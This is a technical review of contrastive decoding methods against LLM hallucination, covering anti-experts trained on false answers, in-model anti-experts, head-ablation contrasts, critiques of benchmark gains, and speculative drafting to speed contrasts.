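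The likely reason is that such training rewards the model for stating a birth date whether or not it has learned the date. The chat model wrote about only 37.5% of the people before fine-tuning and declined the rest, but afterwards it wrote about 99.5%. This change alone could explain the lower score. If the model was still 63.8% accurate on the people it wrote about before, an accuracy of about 7.5% on the others would give the new average. The experiment therefore shows that the model started guessing, but not that it lost knowledge.

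*Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of the problem. Fine-tuning the same chat model on true answers lowered its multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 35.0%, but its summaries of news articles improved slightly on an automatic factuality metric. This fits the explanation, since an article supplies the facts and the model has less need to guess.

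### Subtracting invented facts

Zhang and colleagues' induce-then-contrast decoding trains an anti-expert to state falsehoods and subtracts its predictions. For question answering, the training data were 10,000 false answers from HaluEval, a collection of correct material that ChatGPT rewrote to make it wrong. For biographies, the data were 3,500 accurate biographies that ChatGPT had falsified. A typical edit might change a conference's location from Bangkok to Singapore and leave the rest of the sentence alone, so the anti-expert learns to get facts wrong in otherwise normal prose.

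At each token, the method computes

F = β log p − log p⁻

where p is the chat model's probability and p⁻ the anti-expert's, and applies softmax to the result. A larger β makes the subtraction weaker relative to the chat model's own prediction. At β = 2, this is the anti-expert-only formula from DExperts with a steering strength of 1.

Suppose the question is how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose won the NBA's most valuable player award. The chat model gives "two" 45%, "one" 40% and "three" 15%, while the anti-expert gives them 60%, 15% and 25%. At β = 2, "one", the correct answer, rises to 71% and "two" falls to 23%. The method works here because the chat model already gave the correct answer a high probability and the anti-expert favored the wrong answer "two" more strongly than the chat model did. The method can't supply a fact that the chat model never learned.

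### Multiple-choice answers

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA scores answers that the test supplies. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the best answer gets the highest score. MC2 is the share of probability that all the correct answers receive together, and MC3 measures how often correct answers outscore every incorrect one. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| What the method subtracts | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
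|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| The same model with a prompt to lie | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama-2-7B before chat training | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| 1.3B anti-expert | 43.0 | 65.6 | 38.2 |
| 7B anti-expert | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |

Nearly half of the gain in MC1 didn't require training on false answers. Zhang and colleagues made the 7B anti-expert from the version of Llama 2 without chat training, so subtracting it also amplifies the changes from chat training. Subtracting that version without fine-tuning it raised MC1 by 4.2 points, compared with 8.7 points for the anti-expert.

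The method also worked on other models. The 7B anti-expert raised MC1 from 37.7 to 51.0 for the 70B chat model, and the method raised it from 39.1 to 58.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The amount of training data mattered a lot. An anti-expert trained on 1,000 false answers raised the 7B chat model's MC1 only to 39.1, and one trained on 294 real mistakes that human experts found in the chat model's own answers did about as well (39.2).

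For this test, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 and used no plausibility cutoff, so each token's score depended only on the ratio p/p⁻. This is acceptable for choosing between complete, prewritten sentences but would be unsafe for generating text.

### Freely written answers

The improvement was much smaller for the biographies, with β = 2 and a one-tenth cutoff. The share of correct claims rose from 63.8% to 66.3%, slightly above the 70B chat model's 64.4%. The biographies remained as informative, averaging 46.6 claims compared with 45.7.

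Even this gain may partly reflect more frequent refusals. The steered model wrote biographies of 36.1% of the people instead of 37.5%, or about seven fewer. In the extreme case where those seven biographies would have been entirely wrong, leaving them out would account for the whole improvement. If they would only have been below average, leaving them out would still account for some of it.

GPT-4 also compared steered and ordinary biographies of 80 people. It judged the steered version more factual in 32 cases and less factual in 17. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Fluency was almost even, at 17 to 15 with 48 ties. General ability also changed little. MMLU accuracy fell from 46.4% to 46.0%, and accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 66.4% to 67.3%.

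### An anti-expert inside the model

Zhang and colleagues report that generation took about 1.6 times as long. They call the extra memory negligible because they trained the anti-expert with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. But the add-on applies to Llama 2 before chat training, whose weights differ from the chat model's, so both sets must be in memory. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Learning from Hallucinations*, measured 2.2 times the memory and 1.9 times the latency of the chat model alone.

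They propose building a small anti-expert into the model. A transformer layer contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's internal representation h separately. Kadotani and colleagues add a smaller MLP next to each of these blocks, with a gate that produces a number α between 0 and 1. The combined output is

MLP(h) = MLP_base(h) + σ × MLP_anti(αh)

where σ selects one of three modes. With σ = 1 the model states falsehoods, with σ = 0 it behaves as before, and with σ = −1 it should be more factual than before. If one entry of the original output is 2.0 and the added unit contributes 0.3, that entry becomes 2.3, 2.0 or 1.7. Users only ever get the factual mode.

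Reversing the sign doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more factual, for the same reason that negating a task vector can fail: later layers don't respond linearly. Kadotani and colleagues therefore train the factual mode as well. The original weights stay fixed, and the added units learn to minimise the sum of three losses:

- On half of the false answers, the model runs in the false mode. The loss is the ordinary training error, which makes those answers more probable.
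- On the other half, it runs in the factual mode. The loss is the difference between its predictions and those of induce-then-contrast decoding with a separate, full-sized anti-expert.
- The gate's loss is 1 − α on tokens that affect whether a statement is true and α on all others, so the gate learns to open only where facts are at stake.

To find the tokens that affect truth, the program picks those whose probability under the full anti-expert is at least e (about 2.7) times their probability under the chat model. In "The conference will be held in Singapore", this would probably select "Singapore" but not "held". The false and factual losses also use only these tokens. The full anti-expert is therefore needed only during training.

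| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.0 | 54.6 | 28.0 | 13.2 GB | 2.09 ms |
| Full anti-expert | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 | 28.6 GB | 4.05 ms |
| In-model anti-expert | 40.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 18.4 GB | 2.60 ms |

The in-model version uses 1.4 times the chat model's memory (the paper's abstract gives 1.2, which doesn't match its measurements) and has 1.2 times its latency. It keeps only a third of the full anti-expert's gain in MC1 and less than a tenth of the gain in MC3. It picked the best answer on 327 of the 817 questions, up from 302. It kept more of the MC1 gain on newer models, 60% for Llama-3.2-3B and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the full anti-expert's gains were smaller there.

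Removing the factual loss lowered MC1 to 36.4, below the unmodified chat model, so training the unit on falsehoods and then flipping its sign did not improve MC1 by itself. Without the false loss, MC1 was 37.1, so the factual loss alone was not enough either. The gate and token selection each added about a point.

Kadotani and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so the effect on fluency, informativeness and other tasks is unknown. The full anti-expert produced only small gains on biographies, which is a reason not to expect large gains in free text.

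### Several adapters, and an expert as well

HaluEval contains false answers, false summaries and false dialogue replies, and a single anti-expert has to learn them all. Yang and colleagues give their anti-expert four LoRA add-ons and a gate that mixes them according to the type of request. To recognise types, the program groups the training instructions into 32 clusters and compares each new request with them. They also train a truthful expert in the same way, and combine the models as

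P̃ ∝ P × (P⁺)^β / (P⁻)^γ

This is the DExperts product with separate strengths for the expert and the anti-expert.

With both the expert and the anti-expert, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 50.7 on TruthfulQA MC1, compared with 46.3 for induce-then-contrast decoding. Most of the gain came from the anti-expert, since the score fell to 39.5 without it but only to 48.4 without the expert. Replacing the four add-ons with one gave 48.8, about two points lower than the full method.

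For summaries, the expert helped more than the anti-expert. BERTScore was 82.5 for the chat model, 83.2 with the anti-expert alone, 85.0 with the expert alone and 86.4 with both. In open-ended answers to general requests, the FactKB score rose from 76.4 to 85.8, but induce-then-contrast decoding had already reached 83.5. Yang and colleagues report no human ratings and no direct measure of fluency or variety. In one of their examples, the corrected answer is that diamonds "last between 1 and 4 billion years", which looks more like the age of natural diamonds than how long they last.

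### Damaging the model instead of training it

Other methods produce a less factual model without training on false examples. *DHI* (2026) fine-tunes on true data but changes the loss so that the model learns to get facts wrong. *DeCoRe* (2024) needs no training. It switches off certain attention heads and contrasts the normal model with the damaged one, more strongly when the normal model is uncertain. *HICD* (2025) keeps selected heads on but spreads their attention more thinly, then applies the anti-expert-only formula.

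*NDAD*, which Qiu, Fan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also switches off heads that seem important. From the damaged predictions at several layers it builds a distribution q, which is supposed to represent hallucination, and then changes the logits by

z_new = z − α∇KL(q, p)

where p is the model's normal prediction and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. The gradient works out to p − q, so the step adds α(q − p) to the logits. This moves the prediction towards q, although the paper describes it as moving away from hallucination. The weights behind q depend on how the damaged and normal predictions differ, so q may in practice favour the tokens that damage suppresses, in which case the direction makes sense.

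*NDAD* barely improved on SLED, an earlier method that contrasts layers of the same model, or on switching off random heads. On Llama-2-7B before chat training, the average of the three TruthfulQA scores was 29.1 without steering, 42.9 with either of those methods, and 43.0 with *NDAD*. In MC1, the carefully chosen heads gave two more correct answers out of 817 than random heads did. chipkkang9 (2026), in *[PaRev] NDAD*, a seminar review, concludes that the method can work even though the evidence for its explanation is weak. *NDAD* took 1.34 seconds per example, compared with 1.11 for ordinary generation.

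### Better knowledge or different preferences?

A contrast could raise a test score without making the model better at telling true from false. The clearest evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. Many contrastive methods for these models use a distorted image to produce the bad predictions. POPE, a common test, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture.

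Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, half of them about objects that are present. It says "yes" for 48 of the 50 present objects, but also for 12 of the 50 absent ones, so it is 86% accurate. Lowering the logit of "yes" by the same amount on every question would flip a few borderline answers. If five of the wrong "yes" answers became right and two of the right ones became wrong, accuracy would rise to 89%, even though the model would be no better at recognizing objects.

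Contrastive methods may do little more than this. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the shift from the contrast carried no information about whether the model would hallucinate on a question. This was true at every layer, even where the model had information about which objects were present. The study recommends comparing such methods with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable answer, and with structureless controls. A constant shift like the one in the example would be such a control.

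The plausibility cutoff can also inflate results. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%, random sampling produces "no" one time in twenty. A one-tenth cutoff removes "no", so the model always answers "yes", as in greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) applied the cutoff without contrast and gained about 2.5% on POPE, as much as several contrastive methods had. The 2026 study found that the whole improvement on free-form descriptions came from the cutoff.

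This second objection doesn't apply to the TruthfulQA results of Zhang and colleagues, who used no cutoff there and compared their method with greedy decoding. The first might apply, because their anti-expert learned from false answers made up by ChatGPT. Those answers could also share a style, and penalising that style might favour the cautious answers that TruthfulQA often counts as correct. Training the anti-expert on false summaries instead of false answers still raised MC1 to 45.2, so what it learned was not specific to answering questions. A good control would be to subtract a model trained on true versions of the same answers. If that also raised the score, style would explain much of the gain.

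DoLa subtracts the predictions of a model's early layers from those of its last layer, and its measured benefit depends heavily on the choice of score. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised MC2 from 54.6 to 60.8 but lowered MC1 from 37.6 to 33.0, although better access to facts should have improved both. Its benefit also varies between models. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), DoLa raised MC1 by 9.3 points for LLaMA-7B and 2.5 points for LLaMA-65B, while contrastive methods made Gemma-2-2B worse on a different factuality test. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) reports that methods of this kind can also make a model less faithful to a text it has been given.

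Defenders of contrastive methods could reply that the critics tested poor anti-experts. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) argues that adding noise to an image may not reproduce the mistakes models make, and instead learns the bad signal from examples of actual errors. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) likewise trains a model to hallucinate, and derives a condition for a successful contrast that it describes as necessary but not sufficient. Neither paper answers the 2026 study directly, and a learned anti-expert could shift the balance between "yes" and "no" just as a noisy image can. In their August 2026 survey of decoding methods, Wang and colleagues still call them an effective tool against hallucination. Supporters of the methods now seem to bear the burden of proof, which they could meet by running the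 comparisons the 2026 study recommends.

### Drafting tokens to save time

A language model normally needs one pass through all its layers for each new token, and a logit contrast needs a pass through both models. A model can check several existing tokens in one pass because it can process them in parallel. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small, fast program draft a few tokens, which the large models then check together.

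Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, apply the idea to contrasts. Their drafter proposes five tokens. The base model and the anti-expert each process all five at once, and the program computes the contrast at every position. It accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, P_contrast / P_draft)

and discards everything after the first rejection. It draws the replacement from the tokens to which the contrast gives more probability than the drafter does. If all five pass, the same calculation yields a sixth token for free.

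The text has exactly the same probabilities as without drafting. Suppose the drafter gives A and B 50% each, while the contrast gives them 30% and 70%. The drafter proposes A half the time, and the program accepts it 60% of the time, so A appears 30% of the time. Every rejected A becomes a B, which raises B from 50% to 70%.

Liu and colleagues found that training the drafter to imitate the base model alone worked at least as well in nearly every setting as training it to imitate the contrast. The change made by the contrast is usually small compared with the drafter's own errors. At 81% of positions, the two large models' log probabilities for the contrast's preferred token differed by less than 1, while the drafter was often far from the base model.

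Across programming, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and news summaries, generation averaged 1.65 to 1.95 times the speed of an ordinary contrast, depending on the models and the steering strength. Two earlier methods that use the anti-expert as the drafter were slower, and with Qwen3 at the higher strength they were sometimes slower than the ordinary contrast. A simple drafter that looks for matching word sequences in the preceding text was especially fast on news summaries with Llama 3, at about 2.1 times the speed of the ordinary contrast, presumably because summaries repeat phrases from the article.

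Kadotani and colleagues found that a contrast took 1.9 times as long as the base model alone. These speedups would reduce that to between 0.97 and 1.15 times. But the base model could use a drafter too, so a contrast would still take longer. Drafting also doesn't save memory, since both large models stay loaded and the drafter may need some too.

Liu and colleagues tested ordinary smaller or less trained models as anti-experts, at steering strengths of 0.1 and 0.5. For biographies, Zhang and colleagues used the equivalent of 1.0, with an anti-expert trained to state falsehoods. The trained drafter gave a smaller speedup at 0.5 than at 0.1, so the speedup would probably be smaller still with an anti-expert like Zhang and colleagues'.
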